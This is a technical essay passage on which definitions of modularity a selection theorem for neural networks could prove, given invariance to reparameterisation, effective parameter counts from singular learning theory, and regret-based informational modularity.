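These results justify using neurons as the units when training includes a pressure that favours them and the data meet the right conditions. The theorem supports this for non-negative neurons with an energy penalty, and the noise experiments support it for small networks with divisible tasks. The evidence is weaker for networks trained with L1 penalties.

Training pressures on individual neurons don't justify concluding that a layer has no separate computations when its neurons form no modules. If a layer sits between linear maps and training penalises only squared weights, every rotation of a modular solution performs equally well and has the same penalty. Almost all of those rotations spread each computation over many neurons, so we should expect to find no modules among the neurons of such a layer whether or not its computations are separate.

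## Choosing the definition a selection theorem should prove

A selection theorem has a premise, such as "the network has low loss", and a conclusion, such as "the network has modules". The premise limits which definition of a module the conclusion can use. The argument for this is short and does not come from any of the works cited here, so only its own reasoning supports it.

Suppose a reparameterisation, such as rotating a hidden layer and adjusting the weights around it, never changes whether a network meets the theorem's premise. If a network meets the premise, its reparameterised version does too, so the theorem's conclusion must be true of both. The conclusion therefore cannot depend on the reparameterisation, at least among the networks that the theorem covers.

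Rotating the two-path network's hidden layer by 45 degrees leaves its outputs, and therefore its loss, unchanged. But its neurons form two clear groups before the rotation and none after it. So no theorem can prove from low loss alone that a network's neurons form modules.

This conclusion also holds for a ReLU layer, even though a ReLU normally rules out rotations. If the inputs lie between −1 and 1, we can add 2 to each rotated hidden unit and subtract the effect at the output. The units then never fall below 0.58, so the ReLU changes nothing, and the network has perfect loss with both paths spread over both neurons.

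### Matching the conclusion to the premise

A premise that mentions more than loss can support a more specific conclusion. For a layer between two linear maps, the options line up with the three levels of modularity that Saha and colleagues define:

| Premise | Changes that never affect it | Most specific conclusion possible |
|---|---|---|
| Low loss | Any invertible matrix | Subspaces at any angle |
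| Lowest loss plus L2 penalty | Rotations and reflections | Perpendicular subspaces |
| Lowest loss plus L1 penalty | Reordering and sign flips | Groups of neurons |

For example, the network that represents its inputs 53 degrees apart computes the same function as the two-path network, but its squared weights add up to 5.13 rather than 4, so an L2 penalty rules it out. The penalty does not distinguish the two-path network from its rotations.

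The last column shows only which kinds of theorem the argument doesn't rule out. Whether such a theorem is true depends on the task and the data, as the range-independence theorem shows for neurons with non-negative activity and an energy penalty.

The argument is weaker for theorems about typical trained networks. A claim that training usually produces modules depends on the starting weights and the optimiser, which may treat the neuron axes differently from other directions.

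If the starting weights in each matrix come from a Gaussian distribution with equal variances, and plain gradient descent trains a network whose hidden layer is linear, then every rotation of a trained network's hidden layer is as likely an outcome as the original. The chance of finding modules among the neurons therefore equals the fraction of rotations that have them, averaged over trained networks. If we count the two-path network as modular whenever its axes are within 5 degrees of the right ones, that fraction is 10/90, or 11 per cent, and it is much smaller in wider layers.

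Adam breaks this symmetry, as does drawing each initial weight uniformly from an interval. This makes a theorem about neurons possible, but its proof has to show that the asymmetry favours modules rather than some other arrangement. Qian and colleagues report that stochastic gradient descent on large networks tends not to find modular solutions even when the task is modular. A rotation could be hiding modules in some of these networks, but they might equally have no modules in any basis.

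### Counting the parameters that matter

A selection theorem can use the number of parameters a network really uses as a premise, because this number doesn't depend on the basis. In their 2024 paper on degeneracy, Bushnaq and colleagues use it to argue that training may favour modular networks. They start from singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed to describe learning when many parameter settings give the same function.

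Let *V*(ε) be the volume of the region of weight space where the loss is below ε. The learning coefficient is

λ = lim ε d/dε log *V*(ε), as ε → 0

The volume of the parameter region with loss below ε shrinks roughly like ε^λ as ε decreases. If the loss is the sum of *N* squared parameters, the region is a ball of radius √ε. Its volume is proportional to ε^(*N*/2), so λ = *N*/2. Parameters that don't affect the loss don't affect how fast the volume shrinks. If there are *N*_free of them, λ = (*N* − *N*_free)/2, so 2λ is the number of parameters that affect the loss.

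The theory predicts that learning favours solutions with a low λ. For a Bayesian learner that has seen *n* examples, the probability of a region of equally good solutions falls roughly as *n*^−λ. After 10,000 examples, a solution with two fewer effective parameters than another is therefore about 10,000 times as probable, ignoring constant factors. Gradient descent is not Bayesian learning, so applying this result to networks trained that way requires a further assumption.

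Bushnaq and colleagues change the definition in two ways. First, they replace the training loss with a behavioural loss, the average squared difference between the outputs of the altered and original networks. Networks that compute different functions can have the same training loss, but only those that reproduce the original outputs have zero behavioural loss. The original network also always minimises this loss, even if its training stopped early.

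Second, they measure λ at a chosen tolerance ε instead of taking the limit. This lets them treat small differences in behaviour as noise. The effective parameter count is

*N*_eff(ε) = 2λ_B(ε)

where λ_B(ε) is the rate of shrinkage for the behavioural loss at that tolerance.

The effective parameter count can depend on the loss tolerance ε. For example, if a single parameter *w* has loss 0.01*w*² + *w*⁴, the two terms are equal at *w* = 0.1, where each is 0.0001. The effective count is ½ when ε is well above that level, because the fourth power dominates, and 1 when ε is well below it, because the square dominates. How to choose ε is an open problem. The paper suggests fitting it to the question, for example by using the variation between training runs with different random seeds.

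The count passes the first test for a definition of modularity. Rotating or stretching a hidden layer, with the matching changes to the weights, multiplies *V*(ε) by the same factor at every tolerance, so the rate at which *V*(ε) shrinks doesn't change.

The paper identifies three sources of free parameters:

- **Unused directions in the activations.** If a layer's activations never extend along some direction, every weight that reads that direction is free. If the next layer has 60 neurons, that makes 60 weights.
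- **Directions that later layers ignore.** The weights that write to such a direction can change, at least slightly, without affecting the output.
- **ReLUs that switch on for the same inputs.** Such neurons act as a linear layer, so the weights can mix them and undo the mixture. Two of them provide four free directions, compared with the two that ordinary rescaling gives.

For fully connected ReLU networks, the researchers prove that the first and third kinds are linked to sparse interactions. They construct new coordinates in which each such freedom corresponds to at least one pair of variables in adjacent layers that do not interact. Modules need these missing interactions, but the missing interactions could also be scattered over the whole network without forming modules.

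### Why separate modules keep their free directions

Free directions don't always add up. Compare two losses:

*L*(*w*₁, *w*₂, *w*₃) = *w*₁²  and  *L*(*w*₁, *w*₂) = *w*₁²*w*₂²

In the first case, *w*₂ and *w*₃ can take any values while *w*₁ stays at zero. The best solutions fill a plane, so one of the three parameters matters. In the second case, starting from (0, 0), either parameter can change alone, but not both at once. The best solutions form a cross, which is one-dimensional, so the two free directions count as only one and the effective parameter count is 1 instead of 0.

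The second loss arises whenever two weights in a row make a connection that the network doesn't need. The connection passes on *w*₁*w*₂*x* when it should pass on nothing. If either weight is zero, the other can change and the connection will still pass on nothing.

Now suppose a network consists of two modules that share no inputs, outputs or connections. Its behavioural loss is *L*₁(θ₁) + *L*₂(θ₂), where θ₁ and θ₂ are the weights inside each module. Keeping the total below ε is roughly the same as keeping each part below ε. The volume is therefore roughly the product of the two modules' volumes, and the exponents add:

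*V*(ε) ∝ ε^λ₁ × ε^λ₂ = ε^(λ₁ + λ₂)

No term contains weights from both modules, so moving along a free direction in one cannot block a free direction in the other. If one module has 10 free directions that don't interfere with each other and the other has 5, the network keeps all 15.

A connection between the modules can remove some of them. Suppose the second module reads variables *v*₁ to *v*ₘ from inside the first. A change to the first module's weights might leave its own output intact but alter one of these variables, and so disturb the second module. The paper accounts for this by adding a penalty to the first module's loss:

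*L*₁ + Σ average of (change in *v*ᵢ)²

A direction is certain to stay free only if it preserves the module's outputs and all the variables the module shares. We should expect fewer such directions as the second module reads more independent variables. This is close to the idea that modules have low-dimensional interfaces.

### Adding up the links

Suppose the second module receives *v*ᵢ through a single link of weight *w*ᵢ. A small change in *v*ᵢ then raises the loss by about *w*ᵢ² times the square of that change. If *w*ᵢ is no larger than √ε, the link is too weak to matter at tolerance ε.

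For a stronger link, the increase in loss stays below ε if

average of (change in *v*ᵢ)² < ε/*w*ᵢ²

A weak link therefore constrains *v*ᵢ only to a looser tolerance. To turn this into a cost, write *w*ᵢ = ε^*k*, so that the looser tolerance is ε^(1 − 2*k*). Assume that a link of strength 1 removes γ degrees of freedom, which means that it shrinks the volume by a factor of ε^(γ/2). At the looser tolerance the factor is ε^((1 − 2*k*)γ/2), so the link removes only (1 − 2*k*)γ degrees of freedom. Since *k* = log *w*ᵢ / log ε,

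cost of link *i* = γ(1 − 2 log *w*ᵢ / log ε) = γ log(*w*ᵢ/√ε) / log(1/√ε)

If the links constrain the network independently, their costs add. The total is then proportional to a sum of logarithms. Adding the weights themselves would make two links of strength 0.1 a fifth as costly as one of strength 1. The table gives their costs under the logarithmic rule, in units of γ:

| Tolerance ε | Strength below which a link is free | One link of strength 1 | Two links of strength 0.1 |
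|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.0001 | 0.01 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.000001 | 0.001 | 1 | 1.33 |

At a tolerance of 0.0001, the two arrangements score equally. A looser tolerance favors the two weak links, and a stricter one favors the single strong link. This rule can therefore select different divisions of the same network at different tolerances.

The rule also needs the variables to be on a common scale. If we multiply *v*ᵢ by 10 and divide *w*ᵢ by 10, the network computes the same function, but at a tolerance of 0.0001 the penalty for a link of strength 1 halves. Bushnaq and colleagues intend to apply the rule in the Interaction Basis, which fixes the scale of each variable. They propose finding modules by searching for the division with the lowest total penalty. The search must exclude the division into a single module, which has no penalty.

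### What the degeneracy argument leaves open

The calculation for separate modules holds the weights between them fixed. To see how much this matters, suppose the first module computes *v* = *ax*₁ and *y*₁ = *bv*, and the second computes *y*₂ = *x*₂ + *cv*, with *a* = *b* = 1 initially.

If we hold *c* at 0, *a* can grow while *b* shrinks, so one of them is effectively free. If we hold *c* at 1, growing *a* changes *y*₂, so both matter. The link removes one degree of freedom, as the argument predicts. But if *c* can move, it can shrink along with *b*, and the free direction returns. Two of the three parameters then matter. Two also matter in the separated network, because *c* has to stay at 0 there, so separation has no advantage.

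The tie depends on *v* changing only in size. If a free direction changed *v* in a way that no adjustment to the links could undo, the second module would still block that direction. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge the general problem and say it keeps them from confidently concluding that more modular networks have lower effective parameter counts overall.

They admit several other gaps:

- The argument holds only if all else is equal. Most good solutions might be non-modular, or modularity might raise the count in some other way. Some tasks may have no modular solution with a low loss. They know of no compelling reason for non-modular networks to have an advantage.
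- The logarithmic rule assumes that links act independently and that each would remove a similar number of degrees of freedom at full strength. They expect exact independence to be rare and call the rule a rough starting guess.
- Singular learning theory applies directly only to the global minimum of the loss. The version for finite data is a sketch.
- The three sources of free parameters are not a complete list.
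- The derivation of the Interaction Basis treats activations and gradients as independent, and layers as partly independent of one another. Dropping these assumptions might require more features than dimensions.

If two tasks need the same intermediate result, computing it twice takes twice as many parameters as computing it once. Computing it once and sending it to both modules saves the extra parameters but adds a link or two. Selecting for a low effective count could therefore favour a less separated network, which is still modular but has a third, shared module that communicates with the other two, over a network with two isolated modules.

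Another obstacle is that the degeneracy argument infers a low effective parameter count from separate modules, whereas a selection theorem would have to prove the converse. The converse might fail, because a network could also reach a low count through unused directions or synchronised ReLUs. So far the argument supplies a promising premise and a way to score the conclusion, but no proof that connects them.

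### Low regret and separately available information

A second candidate does come with a proof. In *What Capable Agents Must Know*, Nayebi (2026) sets out to prove selection theorems in johnswentworth's sense, including one about modularity. The theorems start from an agent's performance rather than its parameters.

The agent acts in an environment it can only partly observe. Its history, *h*, is everything it has observed and done so far. A test consists of a sequence of actions and a set of possible observations. Before the environment carries out the actions, the agent bets yes or no on whether they will lead to one of those observations. The agent's memory is some function of the history, *M*(*h*), and its bets depend on the history only through *M*.

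Regret measures how far the agent falls short of the best possible bettor:

regret = 1 − (agent's chance of winning) / (best possible chance of winning)

If the answer is "yes" with probability 0.9, an agent that always bets "no" wins a tenth of the time, so its regret is 1 − 0.1/0.9 = 0.89. In general, if the probability is at least γ away from one half (this γ is unrelated to the cost of a link), betting on the less likely answer has a regret of at least *c*(γ) = 4γ/(1 + 2γ).

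The main step compares two histories that end in the same observation but call for opposite bets. Suppose an agent stands in a grey corridor and must bet on whether the next door leads to a kitchen. If it turned left earlier, the door probably does, and if it turned right, it probably doesn't. If the agent's memory is the same in both cases, it bets "yes" with the same probability *q* in both. It makes the worse bet with probability 1 − *q* in the first case and *q* in the second, which averages to one half whatever *q* is. Its average regret over the two cases is therefore at least *c*(γ)/2, so an agent with low regret can rarely have the same memory after two such histories.

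For modularity, Nayebi divides the tests into separate blocks, where block *i* makes up a fraction *p*ᵢ of all tests. The result is

confusion in block *i* ≤ 2 × average regret / (*p*ᵢ*c*(γ))

Confusion is the probability that a randomly drawn pair of histories share a memory state and that a random test from the block calls for confident, opposite bets on them. The proof applies the previous step to each block. The average regret is the sum of the blocks' regrets, each weighted by *p*ᵢ. No term is negative, so each block's regret is at most the average divided by *p*ᵢ.

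Suppose two blocks are equally common, γ is 0.4 and the average regret is 0.01. Confusion in either block is then at most 0.02/(0.5 × 0.89) = 4.5 per cent. For a block that makes up only 1 per cent of the tests, the bound is above 100 per cent and therefore uninformative.

The agent need not be optimal, its bets can be random, and only its average performance matters. However, the bound is informative only if the evaluation includes enough pairs of histories that look alike at the end but call for confident, opposite bets.

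Nayebi calls the result informational modularity. The memory must hold the information each block requires, but need not store it in separate parts. An agent that remembered its entire history would never confuse two histories, so it would satisfy the bound without dividing its memory. The blocks need not involve different functions either. If we sorted tests about the weather into two blocks by tossing a coin, the theorem would apply to both, although one variable could be enough to answer every test.

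Another of Nayebi's theorems makes the limit clearer. If two agents' regret approaches zero on the same tests, and their memories make no distinctions beyond those the tests require, then their memories must agree up to an invertible recoding. Suppose the first block of tests depends on a bit *s*₁ and the second on an independent bit *s*₂. One agent could store *s*₁ and *s*₂, while another could store *s*₁ and *s*₁ XOR *s*₂ and work out *s*₂ from them.

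| Part removed | First block | Second block |
|---|---|---|
| First agent, *s*₁ | Impaired | Spared |
| First agent, *s*₂ | Spared | Impaired |
| Second agent, *s*₁ | Impaired | Impaired |
| Second agent, XOR | Spared | Impaired |

Both agents bet perfectly and both memories are minimal, but only the first agent shows a double dissociation. In the discussion, Nayebi expects "modular specialization under task factorization" in capable systems, but the theorem does not support that stronger claim.

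By the invariance argument, a theorem cannot infer separate parts from a premise about regret alone. Regret depends only on behaviour, so the premise still holds after any internal change that preserves an agent's behaviour. For example, given enough capacity, we could scramble a modular agent's memory after each step and unscramble it before the next without changing its regret. A theorem that infers separate parts must therefore assume something else as well, such as a limit on size, a penalty on connections or a fact about training.

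### The definitions compared as targets

The table compares the earlier families of definition, and the decomposition into parameter components, as possible conclusions of a selection theorem. The structural definition has two rows because its properties depend on whether the nodes are neurons or features derived from the network's computation.

| Definition | Same for equivalent networks? | Training pressure that could lead to it | Check in a trained network | With superposition |
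|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structural, neurons | No, though missing connections survive rescaling | L1 (mixed evidence), connection costs, noise that grows with activity | Read the weights | Fails |
| Structural, derived features | Yes, if the basis is unique | Perhaps a low effective parameter count | Compute the basis and its graph | Needs more features than dimensions |
| Functional, neurons | No | Energy penalties, competition between blocks | Record activity | The exact theorem excludes it |
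| Causal, subspaces | Yes, apart from the limit on stretching | No theorem yet | Ablate, if the functions are known | No more blocks than dimensions |
| Information-theoretic | Yes within each group, but not if groups mix | A penalty on shared information | Intervene and estimate bits, which is very costly | Depends on the units |
| Parameter components | Yes between linear maps | No theorem yet | Decompose and ablate, but runs differ | Works |

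Training acts directly on the connections between neurons, so if modules are defined by those connections, a proof only has to show that the lowest-loss weights leave some of them at zero. When noise grows with activity, for example, the expected extra loss has an explicit formula in the weights, and a proof could try to find the weights that minimise it. Anyone can then check the result without choosing a dataset or naming any functions. This definition is a good target only when the theorem's premise includes a pressure that singles out neurons.

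Functional definitions have the best mathematical record. The range-independence theorem gives a necessary and sufficient condition for each neuron to encode at most one variable, and no other row has a result this strong. Training can also aim at a functional definition directly. Rossigneux and Haroun's method places no constraint on the weights. Its loss function rewards using a single block of neurons per input while using all the blocks about equally across inputs, and the routing does not use the class labels. A theorem about such a loss should be relatively easy to prove, because the loss directly rewards nearly the property to be proved, but the theorem would have little bearing on networks trained without that loss.

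Users usually want to know whether changing one part of a network will affect the others. Double dissociation is an attractive target mainly because this question is causal. But a dissociation in one layer can be trivial, so the theorem would have to cover a chain of subspaces through the whole network.

A definition based on information applies most widely, because a bit means the same thing in a neural network, a cell or a company, and selection theorems are meant to cover all three. The interventional measure also most directly expresses the idea that modules exchange little information. But a theorem would have to specify the interventions and the precision of the activations, and the resulting quantity would be hard to estimate in any large network.

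Parameter components are the strongest candidate for networks with superposition, because they can separate features that no subspace can. They might also help a proof because, like the learning coefficient, they describe directions in which the weights can change. However, a theorem about them would show that different parts are active on different inputs, not that the parts exchange little information. It would also have to be about a property that all good decompositions share, since different runs find different components.

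### A target that combines two definitions

For layers without superposition, the most promising definition is structural but also has causal consequences. It divides each hidden layer into one subspace per module, keeps the outputs in their original coordinates, and measures the links between different modules from layer to layer. The theorem would have to prove that some such division has only weak links between modules throughout the network. It should also require each module to matter to its own output, which excludes empty modules and the division that puts everything in one module.

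Weak links limit how much ablating one module can damage another. Suppose the second module receives one variable from the first through a weight of 0.1, and that variable is never larger than 1. Setting the variable to zero changes the second module's input by at most 0.1. If the second module at most doubles any difference in its input, its output changes by at most 0.2. Together with the requirement that each module matters to its own output, this limit gives a double dissociation.

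A dissociation in one layer does not imply weak links. The mixing network shows a dissociation in its last hidden layer, but no division of that layer gives the network weak links all the way from inputs to outputs. A theorem about links would therefore prove more than a theorem about ablations in one layer, since it would also imply the causal result that users want.

Suppose a network performs, to within a tolerance ε, a task consisting of two functions of separate inputs. The theorem might state that if the network's effective parameter count is close to the lowest possible for that task and architecture, then the total cost of its links, in the best choice of subspaces, is below a stated bound. Rotating a hidden layer changes neither the premise nor the conclusion, so the statement passes the invariance test. Stretching a layer also changes neither if each variable has a standard scale.

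None of the works discussed here proves this, and the example with *a*, *b* and *c* shows where a proof could fail. A link that the second module can rescale freely adds nothing to the full count, so a low count may not be enough to remove it. An L2 penalty could favor the network without the link. With *c* at 0, the two outputs are *x*₁ and *x*₂. With *c* at 1, the network also needs a second connection from *x*₁ to cancel the unwanted contribution to *y*₂, and both weights add to the penalty. A premise that combines a low effective count with small weights would still allow every rotation, so the theorem's conclusion would have to be about perpendicular subspaces, which ablation can test.
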